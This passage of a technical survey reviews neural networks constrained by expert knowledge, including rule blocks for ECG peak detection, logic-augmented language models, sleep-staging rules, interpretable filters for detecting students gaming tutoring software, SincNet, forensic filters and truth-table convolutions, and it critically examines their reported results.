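where l is the window's width, c is its centre and p is the time of the highest value. This looks like a misprint of the bell curve, whose exponent would be −(p − c)² / (2l²). As printed, with times in seconds and a window 0.18 seconds wide, a peak 0.05 seconds late would multiply the vote by 2.16, and one equally early would multiply it by 0.46. The printed exponent would also change if the times were in samples instead of seconds, which can't be intended.

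With the minus sign and the square restored, both peaks get a factor of 0.96. Even then, a peak at the edge of the window gets 88% of the confidence of one at the centre, because the formula uses l, the full width of the window, where the bell curve needs the standard deviation, which is one sixth of that width. The corrected formula would therefore hardly distinguish well-timed peaks from badly timed ones within a window. It is unclear from the paper which version the software used.

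### Training around a rule with no gradient

The rule block makes yes-or-no decisions, such as which peaks are clear enough to count. A small change in F either leaves a decision unchanged or reverses it, so backpropagation gets no useful gradient through the block. Wang therefore trains the system in two stages, first training f to mark the known R-peaks, then keeping f fixed and training g to make the final prediction from X and R.

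This lets the expert use any program as r. It also keeps F from changing meaning, as KBANN's units can, because the final error never reaches f.

This approach requires someone to label the features as well as the answers. Wang's task needs no extra labels because both are R-peaks, but a face detector would need examples with every eye and nose marked. Fixing f also prevents it from adapting to produce features that would suit the rule better. And if g learns from the same recordings as f, the feature map may be cleaner during training than on new recordings, which could lead g to rely on the rule too much.

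### Large gains for small networks

The data came from a company's single-lead device, which measures the voltage between the left and right arms. The dataset had 16,600 recordings of 684 people, with about 260,000 labelled R-peaks. An older algorithm produced the first labels, and experts corrected the suspicious ones. Wang trained on 80% of the recordings and tested on the rest, comparing ReNN with a single convolutional network like f. The table shows the total number of missed and false peaks for the 50,363 heartbeats in the test set. The number of channels is the number of filters in each layer.

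| Channels | Single network | ReNN | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 142 | 65% |
| 8 | 180 | 48 | 73% |
| 16 | 138 | 66 | 52% |
| 32 | 111 | 81 | 27% |
| 64 | 73 | 67 | 8% |

The rule clearly helped the small networks. At 64 channels the difference is only six errors, which could easily be chance. ReNN's errors rose from 48 to 81 as its networks grew from 8 to 32 channels, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs. Wang gives only one result for each size.

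ReNN contains two networks, so it needs about twice the computation of the single network with the same number of channels. The extra computation doesn't explain ReNN's gain at 8 channels. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the weights in a convolutional layer, so the single network with 16 channels needs about twice the computation of ReNN with 8, yet it made 138 errors to ReNN's 48.

Longer context is a more plausible explanation. Only ReNN had information from outside a 0.64-second stretch. Wang mentions that extra pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values, would extend the single network's reach, but didn't test such a network. The experiment therefore shows that information about neighbouring beats is useful, but not that a handwritten rule is the best way to supply it. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) has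 the kind of controls that would help. It compares a cascade of networks with two single networks that have the same total number of parameters, one that is simply wider and one whose receptive field spans the full eight-second input.

The sample is a bigger problem. Most of the people were healthy, 97% of the recordings had an SDNN below 0.06 seconds, and only 26 had one above 0.1. A random fifth of the data would contain about five of those 26, far too few to test the rule in the range where it is weakest. Wang also split the data by recording rather than by person. Each person had 24 recordings on average, so most people probably appear in both the training and the test data, and the results are weak evidence of how well ReNN works on people it wasn't trained on.

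A premature heartbeat, for instance, breaks the rhythm, so the rule gives it little support even when its shape is clear. *Peak-Detector* (2026) tests for this by counting how many premature beats its system locates to within 50 milliseconds. Errors in locating beats also affect later steps. In *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), another system for diagnosing irregular rhythms, the classifier needs the beat positions from the peak detector to work reliably.

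Wang suggests using these conflicts for diagnosis. If F has a strong peak and the final output doesn't, someone should check whether the peak is noise or a genuine premature beat. This is a sensible use of a readable intermediate step, but g also receives the original signal, so its output may not depend on the rule. When the output differs from F, the cause may be R or something else that g has learned to detect in X. Replacing R with zeros or shuffled values on the test recordings would show how much g depends on it, but Wang reports no such test.

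### Rules attached to named units

Li and Srikumar (2019), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic*, avoid two-stage training by writing the rule as a formula with a usable slope. They start with an existing network in which some units already have a clear meaning, and add a term to the unit for the rule's conclusion:

y = g( Wx + ρ × d(z) )

Here g is the activation function, Wx is the unit's usual weighted sum, z holds the values of the units named in the rule's conditions, and d(z) measures how fully those conditions are met. The formulas for d come from *Logical Neural Networks*, with β and every weight set to 1. For n conditions, d(z) is max(0, z₁ + … + zₙ − n + 1) if they are joined by AND and min(1, z₁ + … + zₙ) if they are joined by OR.

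The designer chooses ρ, the strength of the rule. Suppose two conditions have values of 0.9 and 0.8, so that d is 0.7, and the unit uses the logistic curve. If its weighted sum is −1, its value is 0.27 without the rule, 0.60 with ρ = 2, and 0.99 with ρ = 8. The rule is a suggestion when ρ is small and approaches a hard constraint as ρ grows. The added term has no trainable weights, but corrections can still pass back through d to the units that supply the conditions, unless an AND rule is far from satisfied. When the conditions are 0.4 and 0.5, for example, d is zero, and a small change in either condition leaves it at zero.

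The main tests were on language. Networks for reading comprehension often have attention units, which represent how strongly a word in the question matches a word in the passage. One rule strengthens the match if ConceptNet, a public database of word relations, lists the words as related. The rule raised the F1 score from 57.5 to 61.5 with 10% of the training data, and from 75.7 to 77.4 with all of it. Li and Srikumar note that this rule is essentially the same as giving the network word relatedness as an extra input, so the gain may come more from the database than from the logic.

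A second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With 1% of the training data, the same kind of rule raised accuracy from 61.2% to 64.9%. With all the data, accuracy was 86.9% with the rule and 87.1% without it. Under another rule, one sentence could not follow from the other if each had an important word with no match in the other. Li and Srikumar found many counterexamples to this rule, but at low strength it still raised accuracy by 1.3 points with 1% of the data.

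This method handles rules one at a time, in the direction the network computes. *LogicMP* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a layer for rules that depend on one another. The layer repeatedly updates the probability of each statement given the current probabilities of the others, and can be added to any network.

Passing corrections back through a rule can also change what its conditions mean. In *Integrating User Rules into Neural Text Inference*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues trained networks to detect keywords for news alerts, then combined the results with logic. In one version, AND was the minimum of the detectors' values and OR was the maximum, so only the detectors could learn. This version's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 94.1% after training on the final labels.

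The detectors had to change because recognising the word "typhoon" was not enough for the task. Articles about a typhoon emergency and articles about the sunny day after it both contain the word, but only the emergency articles should trigger an alert. After training, the detectors probably respond to something closer to "typhoon as an emergency", although their labels stay the same.

### Networks that must select a rule

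In *Deep Neural Networks Constrained by Decision Rules* (Okajima and Sadamasa, 2019), the network selects a rule from a list instead of predicting an answer directly, and the rule determines the answer. The rules' conditions refer to simple features, such as whether a film review contains the word "horrible". Each rule has a probability for each answer, calculated by counting the training examples that meet its conditions. If 94 of 100 training reviews containing "horrible" are negative, the rule gives "negative" a probability of 0.93, after a small correction that avoids probabilities of exactly zero or one.

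The network uses the full input to score every rule. It then discards the rules whose conditions are false for this case and converts the other scores into probabilities. If four rules have scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0, and the first doesn't apply, the remaining three get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training uses the average of the rules' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. After training, the system uses only the most probable rule. The constraint is hard because every prediction comes with a rule that applies to the case and favours the predicted answer.

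The constraint had almost no effect on accuracy. On the film reviews, the error rate was 13.4%, compared with 13.6% for the unconstrained network and 26.3% for a decision tree. Okajima and Sadamasa could also limit the number of rules. With at most 100 rules, the error rate stayed close to that of the unconstrained network on most of their eight datasets. With at most ten, it rose on all eight, in one case from 12.0% to 34.8%.

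But the rule doesn't explain why the network selected it. In a later test on the film reviews, the most frequently used rule applied to reviews that contained none of the words "lame", "minutes", "no" or "bad", 63% of which are positive. Another rule, used 972 times, applied to any review without the word "both", which has a 51% probability of being positive.

The ten most common rules covered 11,356 of the 25,000 test reviews. Based on the rules' stated probabilities, a network with no other information would make about 3,770 errors on those reviews alone. This network made about 3,350 errors on the whole test set, an error rate of 13.4%. It must therefore be using other information in the review to choose among the true rules. The chosen rule is true and supports the answer, but much of the reasoning happens before the network selects it.

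Okajima and Sadamasa then added 2,223 rules from a dictionary of positive and negative words and gave them more weight in the selection. The error rate was 14.5% when 62% of the selected rules were human-made, and 23% when 91% were. At 91%, the rule selected most often was a default rule that gives each answer a probability of 50% and provides no explanation.

### Recent medical systems with better controls

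*StageGuard* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of rules from the effect of the network around them more carefully, by testing six existing networks with and without rules about sleep on four datasets. The networks divide a recording into short periods and label each one as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep, or only as wake or sleep in one dataset. Healthy sleepers rarely go straight from wakefulness to REM, and stages usually last for a minimum time.

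StageGuard adds a penalty for rare transitions during training, then searches for the most probable sequence of stages that meets the minimum durations. It gives a rare transition a probability of 0.001, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for a typical one. A direct change from wakefulness to REM therefore needs about 100 to 300 times as much support from the signal. This search is the last step, so no later network can override it.

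Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons and fell by 0.1 points in the other two. One network's average error in REM latency, the time until REM sleep begins, fell from 21.3 to 8.7 minutes on recordings from mice. Some of the accuracy gain may come from simple smoothing. The wake-or-sleep dataset has no rare transitions, so only the rules against rapid changes apply, and accuracy still rose by up to 3.3 points.

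The rules also made the results too regular. The rare kinds of transition made up 2.1% of all transitions in the human experts' labels, between 3.6% and 12.3% in the output of the networks alone, and between 0.1% and 0.8% with StageGuard. Direct transitions from wakefulness to REM are a sign of narcolepsy, so the rule may suppress the events a doctor is looking for, as with premature heartbeats. StageGuard still allows these transitions when the evidence is strong enough.

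In *TRACE*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether the medical content of the knowledge mattered. Their ECG network compresses each recording into 32 numbers, divided into separate groups for blood supply, heart structure and electrical conduction. Each diagnosis can use only its own group, except "normal", which uses all three. For instance, the part that diagnoses thickened heart muscle receives only the eight numbers for structure.

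On PTB-XL, a public collection of ECGs, dividing the numbers into groups helped, but it hardly mattered whether the division made medical sense. Removing the groups and a penalty that keeps them distinct lowered the AUROC by 1.7 percentage points and the F1 score by 11.3. When Jia and colleagues instead kept the network's size the same and assigned the diagnoses to groups arbitrarily, the AUROC stayed within 0.34 points and the F1 score did not change significantly.

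Jia and colleagues conclude that the medical grouping makes the network easier to audit without lowering its F1 score. This holds when the comparison is with arbitrary groups, but TRACE did less well against unrestricted networks. On a third dataset with nine diagnoses, its F1 score was 64.5, against 70.5 for the best ordinary network trained on the same data. Three diagnoses there had to share a group of eight numbers. Changing the group sizes from 16, 8 and 8 to 8, 12 and 12 reduced the score to 18.9, so the result depended heavily on the group sizes, which medical knowledge can't determine.

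## Convolutional filters restricted to patterns an expert can read

The rules in ReNN and the groups in TRACE act on features from ordinary convolutional filters, whose freely learned weights rarely form a pattern an expert would recognise. Designers can restrict the filters too. One approach pushes every weight towards 0 or 1, so that a filter becomes a checklist. Another limits the filters to a family of known shapes, such as edges at different angles, so that few or no parameters have to be learned.

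### Checklists of student actions

Students "game the system" when they exploit a tutoring program to get answers without learning, such as by guessing systematically or clicking through the hints. In 2014, Paquette, de Carvalho and Baker had an expert think aloud while judging records of student actions, and turned the expert's reasoning into 13 patterns. In one pattern, a student asks for help while looking for the last hint, which gives the answer, then enters a wrong answer, then a similar wrong answer.

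Pinto and Paquette designed their network to learn patterns of the same form. The data cover 59 students who used the program Cognitive Tutor Algebra for a school year. An expert had labelled 10,397 short clips of their actions and found gaming in 708 of them, or 6.8%. Pinto and Paquette kept the clips with exactly five actions, about 85% of the total, and used 5,249 for training, 1,313 for tuning and 2,170 for testing.

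Each clip is a table with a column for every action and a row for every yes-or-no feature, such as "searching for the last hint" or "similar answer". A filter is a smaller table, three actions wide. A 1 in the filter means the feature must be present, and a 0 means it doesn't matter. A filter can require something to be absent only if the absence has its own row, such as "did not read the error message".

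The network has 2,048 filters, and four penalties in the loss push them towards readable patterns. In the table, m is the sum of a filter's weights for one action, and s is the sum for the three submission types (help request, correct attempt and incorrect attempt). The values of r, a and b are made up.

| What the penalty discourages | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights other than 0 and 1 | absolute value of w² − w | 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 |
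| Many features in one action | ReLU(r^(a − m) − b) | With r = 0.5, a = 4 and b = 1: 0 for four features, 1 for five, 3 for six |
| Several submission types in one action | ReLU(s − 1) | 1 if the filter requires both "help" and "incorrect" |
| Impossible combinations | the smaller of (average help weight)² and (average attempt weight)² | 0.04 if the averages are 0.4 and 0.2 |

The second formula works only if r is below 1, because otherwise adding features would lower the penalty. The last two penalties reflect how the program records actions. Every action has exactly one submission type, and features of help requests never occur together with features of attempts, so a filter that breaks either rule can never match an action completely.

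### A matching layer with nothing to learn

Most convolutional networks multiply each filter's response by a learned weight and add up the results, so explaining a prediction requires both the weights and the filters. Pinto (2024) presented an earlier version of the network that worked this way, with binary filters followed by a learned layer. The 2025 version replaces that layer with a fixed calculation, so the filters are its only learned parameters.

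The network slides each filter along the clip and keeps its highest response. It divides this by the sum of the filter's weights, and the result, z, is the share of the filter's conditions that the student's actions meet. A sigmoid like the one in INN, with its threshold at 0.99 and a high steepness t, then turns z into something close to a yes or no:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−t(z − 0.99)))

Suppose a filter has four ones and t is 100. If the actions meet all four conditions, z is 4/4 = 1 and a is 0.73. If they meet only three, z is 0.75 and a is practically zero. The cutoff is 0.5, so only the full match passes.

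The last step combines the filters with a soft maximum, an average in which larger values count for much more:

output = sum of sᵢaᵢ, where sᵢ = e^(aᵢ/τ) / (sum of e^(aⱼ/τ) over all filters)

With 2,048 filters, τ has to be very small. If one filter scores 0.73 and the rest score 0, τ = 0.1 gives an output of 0.31 and the network misses the match, while τ = 0.05 gives an output of 0.73.

The trained network can be written as an OR of ANDs, like the rule sets in RENN+, except that training chooses the conditions. A clip counts as gaming if it meets every condition of at least one filter. This holds only if training leaves the unwanted weights in the filters very close to zero. The sum in the division includes these weights, so if they add up to more than about 0.04 in a four-condition filter, z can stay below 0.99 even when a clip meets all four conditions.

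### Adding the constraints in stages

A network that starts with all these constraints has little room to learn. Pinto and Paquette therefore phase them in. At first, most of the output comes from an ordinary learned layer, and the matching layer's share α rises gradually:

output = (1 − α) × ordinary output + α × matching output

Once α passes a low threshold, they freeze the ordinary layer's weights and train only the filters. The four penalties also start at zero and grow, each on its own schedule.

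The order in which the matching layer and penalties were added mattered. The network often struggled to learn patterns that matched the clips exactly when the matching layer was added late, and the weights got stuck when the binary penalty was added early. The weights probably got stuck because, between 0 and 1, the binary penalty is highest at 0.5, so a weight near 0 has to pass through higher penalties to reach 1. The best results came from starting with the matching layer, then adding the penalties for impossible combinations, multiple submission types and too many features, and finally the binary penalty.

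Even so, training eventually stalled. Pinto and Paquette switched off one constraint at a time and traced the problem to the combination of binary weights and exact matching. The four-condition filter shows how this combination can stall training. At z = 0.75, the slope of the sigmoid with t = 100 is about 0.000000004, so the gradient gives almost no information about which missing condition to drop. If a weight does start to change, the binary penalty pushes it back to its previous value.

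Their remedy was to restart training periodically, in 50 "eras" of 200 passes through the data each. After each era, they saved the filters and gave new random weights to those that were empty or had a precision below 0.3 (precision is the share of flagged clips that really are gaming). They also reset the penalties to zero and phased them in again, but left the matching layer on. They describe this as workable but not ideal.

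The 50 eras produced 102,400 filters, including repeats.

| Step | Filters left |
|---|---|
| All filters from all eras | 102,400 |
| Precision above 0.3 | 25,981 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 1,359 |
| Filters covered by a more general filter removed | 210 |
| Used in the final model | 132 |

One filter covers a second if all its conditions also appear in the second, because it then matches every clip that the second matches. To choose the final set, Pinto and Paquette ranked the 210 patterns by precision on the training clips and checked how well the best patterns worked together on the tuning clips. The final model is therefore a list of rules selected from 50 rounds of search, more like the output of a rule-mining program than a network from a single training run.

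### As accurate as the expert's patterns, but different

With so few gaming clips, accuracy is a poor guide, since a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 94% of the time. The main measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two sets of labels with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The network agrees with the expert's labels on 90.9% of the test clips. If it had flagged the same number of clips at random, the agreement would have been about 86.6%, so kappa is 0.043 / 0.134, or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

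| Model | Kappa | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier machine-learned model | 0.218 | 0.691 | | |
| The expert's 13 patterns | 0.330 | | 0.307 | 0.528 |
| Simple statistical models using features based on the expert's reasoning | 0.376 | 0.876 | | |
| Network with 132 learned patterns | 0.319 | 0.847 | 0.324 | 0.422 |

Recall is the share of gaming clips that a model finds. The published rates imply roughly 135 gaming clips in the test set. The network flagged about 176 clips, of which about 57 were gaming. At the rates in the table, the expert's patterns would flag about 232, of which about 71 would be gaming. Which is better depends on whether a teacher minds missed cases more than false alarms. The comparison may be slightly uneven, because the figures for the expert's patterns come from earlier work that may have included clips of other lengths.

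None of these models comes close to the agreement that people can reach. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), two researchers discussed the signs of gaming, then separately labelled the same 100 clips and reached a kappa of 0.86. The comparison is rough because their clips came from a different tutoring program and were eight actions long.

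The network appears to have overfitted to some extent, meaning that it learned accidents of the training data, although Pinto and Paquette take the test result as a sign that it did not. In their figures, the network's kappa fell from 0.541 on the training clips to 0.319 on the test clips, while that of the expert's patterns fell from 0.430 to 0.330. The selection of patterns may have contributed, because some will have had high precision on the training clips by luck.

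The network did not learn any of the expert's patterns. On average, 13.5 entries had to change to turn a learned filter into an expert pattern, and only three pairs were within five changes of each other. Much of this distance comes from the learned filters having more features, 12.0 on average compared with 4.9 for the expert's three-action patterns. An average filter and an average pattern with no features in common would be 16.9 changes apart, so a typical pair shares fewer than two features.

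The learned filters were long, even though one penalty was meant to keep them short and the selection had already removed longer versions of the same pattern. Pinto and Paquette suspect that the constraints were too restrictive and trapped training in local minima. The threshold in the penalty may also have allowed too many features, because it applies to each action separately, and 12 features over three actions is only four per action.

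### Can people use 132 patterns?

The network's explanations are faithful by construction, because it flags a student only when a filter matches. How easy they are to understand depends on the question. A teacher can see why the network flagged a student by checking about 12 conditions in one pattern, but to see why it did not flag someone, the teacher would have to confirm that none of the 132 patterns match. Auditing the whole model means reading nearly 1,600 conditions, compared with about 66 in the expert's 13 patterns.

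Pinto and Paquette suggest showing a matching pattern as a grid, a bulleted list or a short text written by a language model. The text would be the easiest to read, but it would bring back the problem of faithfulness, because someone would have to check that the language model described the filter correctly.

Pinto's (2025) dissertation, *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection*, reports tests with readers, which the 2025 paper lacked. Education researchers, whether or not they knew machine learning, used the explanations to predict the network's outputs accurately and to say what would change them. In a separate interview, an expert judged most of the learned patterns to be valid signs of gaming, though the earlier expert model didn't include them.

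This is good evidence that people can follow individual explanations, and it makes the failure to rediscover the expert's patterns seem less worrying. But with exact matching, predicting an output may require little more than checking a list of conditions, which is different from understanding what the whole model has learned. The evidence that the patterns are valid also comes from a single expert. Earlier work found that the expert's 13 patterns transferred to other learning environments better than a machine-learned model did. A similar test would show whether the 132 patterns describe gaming in general or only in this group of 59 students.

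The design also depends on features that already have meanings, which in this case experts had supplied years before. Sound and images don't have named rows, so designers have to restrict the filters another way.

### Band-pass filters for speech

A filter for raw sound might have 251 weights, one for each of 251 consecutive measurements of air pressure. Engineers understand such a filter by its effect on different frequencies. A band-pass filter, for instance, lets through the frequencies between two cut-offs and blocks the rest. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, built a network whose first layer can contain only filters of this kind. The weight at position n, counted from the centre, is

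g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

The cut-offs f₁ and f₂ are the only learned numbers. If the recording has 16,000 measurements per second and the filter passes 100 to 300 Hz, f₁ is 100/16,000 and f₂ is 300/16,000. The centre weight is 0.025, and the weight 40 places away, half a cycle of a 200 Hz tone, is −0.016. The filter is a short 200 Hz wave that fades out on both sides. Because a perfect band-pass filter would be infinitely long, SincNet multiplies the weights by a fixed curve that tapers the ends.

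A first layer with 80 filters of 100 weights each has 8,000 parameters if every weight is learned, and 160 in SincNet. *Acoustic Model Adaptation from Raw Waveforms with SincNet* (2019) notes that SincNet has two parameters per filter regardless of filter length. With the 251-weight filters that Ravanelli and Bengio used, this saves about 20,000 parameters, a tiny share of a network whose fully connected layers have more than eight million. Any gain in accuracy therefore has to come from the shape of the filters, not the size of the network.

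The task was to recognise speakers after training on a few sentences from each, which came to 12 to 15 seconds of speech per speaker in the larger dataset. The table gives the percentage of test sentences that each system assigned to the wrong speaker.

| First stage of the system | TIMIT (462 speakers) | LibriSpeech (2,484 speakers) |
|---|---|---|
| SincNet | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Freely learned filters | 1.65 | 1.00 |
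| Fixed filter bank (FBANK) | 0.86 | 1.55 |
| Other hand-designed features (MFCC) | 0.99 | 2.02 |

On TIMIT, SincNet made about half as many errors as the free filters, but it did no better than a standard filter bank with no learned cut-offs. With three test sentences per speaker, SincNet's 0.85% is only about 12 errors, and the free filters' 1.65% is about 23. On LibriSpeech, learning the filters clearly helped, and the free filters did almost as well as SincNet, though they needed 1,800 passes through the data instead of 1,200. SincNet was the only system that did well on both datasets.

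The learned cut-offs make sense to a speech scientist. Added together, the filters respond most strongly around the pitch of the voice, near 500 Hz, and from 900 to 1,400 Hz. The two higher regions match formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another. The free filters have no such clear peaks. Some look noisy, and others pass several bands. But reading the first layer doesn't explain how SincNet identifies a speaker, because five more layers with ordinary weights follow it.

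The restriction excludes any filter that passes two bands. A voice produces energy at multiples of its pitch, and a free filter can pick out several of these, whereas SincNet needs a separate filter for each band and a later layer to combine them. Ravanelli and Bengio call multi-band filters incongruous, but the LibriSpeech result suggests that they do little harm when there is enough data. SincNet's filters are also symmetric, so a single filter gives a sudden onset the same peak response as a sudden stop. The filters don't learn how much to amplify the signal. Ravanelli and Bengio leave that to the later layers, which can scale each filter's output.

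### Filters that suppress the picture

In image forensics, the content of a picture gets in the way. Someone checking whether a photograph has been altered cares about slight irregularities in how neighbouring pixels relate, but an ordinary convolutional network tends to learn about the objects in the scene. Bayar and Stamm, in *A Deep Learning Approach to Universal Image Manipulation Detection*, introduced a first layer that works against this. As *MVSS-Net* (2021) describes it, each filter predicts the centre pixel from its neighbours and returns the error:

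centre weight = −1, sum of all other weights = 1

On a patch of uniform brightness the prediction is always right, so the response is zero. Elsewhere, the responses can reveal an edit. Suppose someone enlarges a row of pixels with brightnesses 10, 14, 20 and 22 by inserting the average between each neighbouring pair, which gives 10, 12, 14, 17, 20, 21 and 22. The filter (0.5, −1, 0.5) gives 0, 0.5, 0, −1 and 0. The zero at every second position shows that the row has been enlarged, and it would appear whatever the picture showed.

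A 5 × 5 pixel filter has 25 weights, and the two conditions leave 23 of them free. So the restriction saves almost no parameters, and its purpose is to control what the filters respond to.

Enforcing this constraint can disturb training. SincNet calculates its filters from the cut-off frequencies, so they always have the right form. With this constraint, ordinary training changes the weights first, and the program restores the two conditions after each step by resetting the centre weight and dividing the others by their sum. *Noise and Edge Based Dual Branch Image Manipulation Detection* (2022) gives an example in which the other weights add up to −0.01. Dividing by that sum makes each of them 100 times larger and reverses its sign, so a weight of 0.3 becomes −30. The later layers were trained on much smaller values, so training becomes unstable.

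Bayar and Stamm report an average accuracy of 99.10% in detecting several kinds of edit. According to *Universal Image Manipulation Detection using Deep Siamese Convolutional Neural Network* (2018), the edits were two kinds of smoothing (Gaussian and median filtering), added noise, and resampling, which includes enlargement. In their later paper *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bayar and Stamm report up to 99.97% and say that the network stays accurate when the test images come from a different camera model than the training images. These figures measure the accuracy of the whole network, so they are weak evidence of what the constraint itself contributes.

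Comparisons with a fixed alternative are more informative. Forensic researchers often use SRM filters, which are fixed high-pass filters that keep fine detail and remove broad areas of brightness. *MVSS-Net* uses the constrained layer instead because it worked better. But the advantage isn't universal. In *Design Principles of Convolutional Neural Networks for Multimedia Forensics*, Bayar and Stamm tested design choices that included a constrained first layer and a fixed high-pass filter, and found that the right choices depend on the forensic task.

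The restriction rules out any filter that responds to brightness itself, so the layer can't tell a white wall from a black one. Outlines of objects can still get through, because if one neighbour has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, the filter subtracts one pixel from the next and acts as a simple edge detector. MVSS-Net also gives the original image to a second branch, which restores what the constrained layer leaves out.

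Detectors built with these filters are not transparent, even though each filter has a clear purpose. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) points out that deep forensic networks, including those with this layer, have millions of parameters, and that it is hard to tell which traces led them to report a forgery.

### Edges and lines from a circle or a Klein bottle

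For general image recognition, the knowledge comes from studying photographs. Researchers who cut natural images into tiny patches found that the patches cluster around a particular surface, and that the filters of trained networks often end up there as well. The surface is a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside. Each point on it has two angles, and each point corresponds to a small picture. Love, Filippenko and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Deep Learning*, use those pictures as filters:

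F(x, y) = sin(θ₂) × u + cos(θ₂) × (2u² − 1), where u = x cos(θ₁) + y sin(θ₁)

The coordinates x and y run from −1 to 1 across the patch. The angle θ₁ sets the direction of the pattern, and θ₂ sets its type. At θ₂ = 90° the formula reduces to u, which goes steadily from dark to light and acts as an edge detector. At θ₂ = 0° it reduces to 2u² − 1, a dark line with lighter bands on either side. Other values of θ₂ blend the two. The edge detectors in all directions form a circle on the Klein bottle, and a simpler version of the network uses only these.

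To make a 3 × 3 filter, Love and colleagues add up F over each of nine squares. For θ₁ = 0, the edge filter's columns have weights of −0.30, 0 and 0.30, and the line filter's have −0.02, −0.41 and −0.02. The lighter bands disappear at this size. The edge filter gives zero on a uniform patch, as a forensic filter would, but the line filter responds to overall brightness as well as to lines.

These first-layer filters stay fixed throughout training. The second layer learns its weights, but its filters correspond to points on the same circle or surface as the first layer's, and a mask allows connections only between nearby points. For example, with 16 edge directions spaced 22.5° apart and a limit of 45°, each filter receives input from five directions instead of 16. As with SincNet, fixing the filters removes only a small share of the network's parameters. Fixing 64 filters of 3 × 3 removes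 576 parameters, while the first fully connected layer has at least 18 million for images of 28 × 28 pixels.

The main benefit is better accuracy on images that differ from the training images. After training on the handwritten digits in MNIST, the Klein-bottle network correctly identified 30% of the digits in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. An ordinary network of the same size identified 10%, which is no better than guessing. When trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST, the Klein-bottle network reached over 60%. But 30% is a poor result, and both networks were small, with two convolutional layers, and were trained for only five passes through the data.

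For video, the designers added filters in which the edges and lines move or rotate. Using every possible motion would have required 1,296 filters even on a coarse grid, so they chose a few kinds that seemed most useful. They put these filters in the first layer of a 12-layer network and left the rest unchanged. On UCF-101, a collection of clips of 101 human activities, this network reached 70% accuracy after 100 training passes, compared with 55% for the ordinary network. In a transfer test between two other video collections, the scores were about 65% and 52%, a difference of only about four videos in a test set of 29.

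Love and colleagues also tried fixed Gabor filters, which engineers have long used for edges and textures. The Klein-bottle filters did as well or better, but the results were similar enough to suggest that part of the gain comes from having any sensible edge filters from the start. The case for readability is more informal and rests on a picture of one handwritten 5, in which the fixed filters mark edges and lines while some of the learned ones show odd patterns.

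Every filter in this family is constant along one direction, so none can represent a spot, a corner or a checkerboard. Later layers can build some of these patterns from edges and lines, but they can't recover information the first layer discarded. The formula also doesn't account for colour. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026) proposes a looser version, in which the network learns which parts of the surface to draw filters from.

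In physics, the shape of a filter can itself be readable. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) uses small filters shaped like Tetris pieces to study grids of quantum spins, each pointing up or down. After training, the researchers can rewrite a filter's averaged output as a weighted sum of correlations between neighbouring spins, quantities physicists already use. The method requires listing every smaller pattern inside the filter. A 3 × 3 filter has 400 of these and a 4 × 4 filter has 57,856, so the method is practical only for small filters.

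## Convolutions small enough to write out as truth tables

If a filter reads only a few zeros and ones, a computer can list its output for every combination of inputs. This list, called a truth table, has 2ⁿ rows for n inputs. It describes the filter completely, so it can replace the weights.

Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2022), in *A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture*, build whole networks from such filters. The filters have real-valued weights during training, but a step function outputs 1 if a filter's result is positive and 0 otherwise. Like ReNN's rule block, the step gives backpropagation no useful gradient, so training treats it as a sloping line when computing gradients. After training, each filter's truth table replaces its weights.

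### From sixteen rows to one formula

One example in the paper is a filter with four inputs, x₀ to x₃, and weights of 10, −1, 3 and −5. Three of the paper's sums are off by one, which doesn't affect the outputs. The table gives the corrected sums.

| x₀x₁x₂x₃ | Sum | Output | x₀x₁x₂x₃ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 10 | 1 |
| 0001 | −5 | 0 | 1001 | 5 | 1 |
| 0010 | 3 | 1 | 1010 | 13 | 1 |
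| 0011 | −2 | 0 | 1011 | 8 | 1 |
| 0100 | −1 | 0 | 1100 | 9 | 1 |
| 0101 | −6 | 0 | 1101 | 4 | 1 |
| 0110 | 2 | 1 | 1110 | 12 | 1 |
| 0111 | −3 | 0 | 1111 | 7 | 1 |

Every row with x₀ = 1 has an output of 1. In the other rows, the output is 1 only when x₂ is 1 and x₃ is 0. The sixteen rows therefore reduce to

x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃)

The formula leaves out x₁ because its weight of −1 is too small to change any output. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure, finds such formulas automatically.

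As the filter slides along the input, the formula becomes a different rule at each position. Suppose the input is six facts about a person: over 34, male, went to university, married, born in the US, born in France. If the filter moves two places at a time, it produces two rules:

- over 34, or went to university and is not married
- went to university, or was born in the US and not in France

The end of the second rule is redundant, since nobody is born in both countries. An expert can mark the four rows where x₂ and x₃ are both 1 as "don't care" at this position. The algorithm then gives those rows whichever values make the formula shortest. The rule becomes "went to university, or was born in the US", which changes no prediction about a real person. In a network trained on census data, such edits cut the number of logic gates from 2,156 to 1,475 with no loss of accuracy.

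Correcting a rule is a bigger step. An expert who thinks marriage is irrelevant could delete "and is not married" from the first rule by changing the outputs at that position for rows 0011 and 0111 to 1. This changes the rule's result for married graduates aged 34 or under, so someone has to test the network again.

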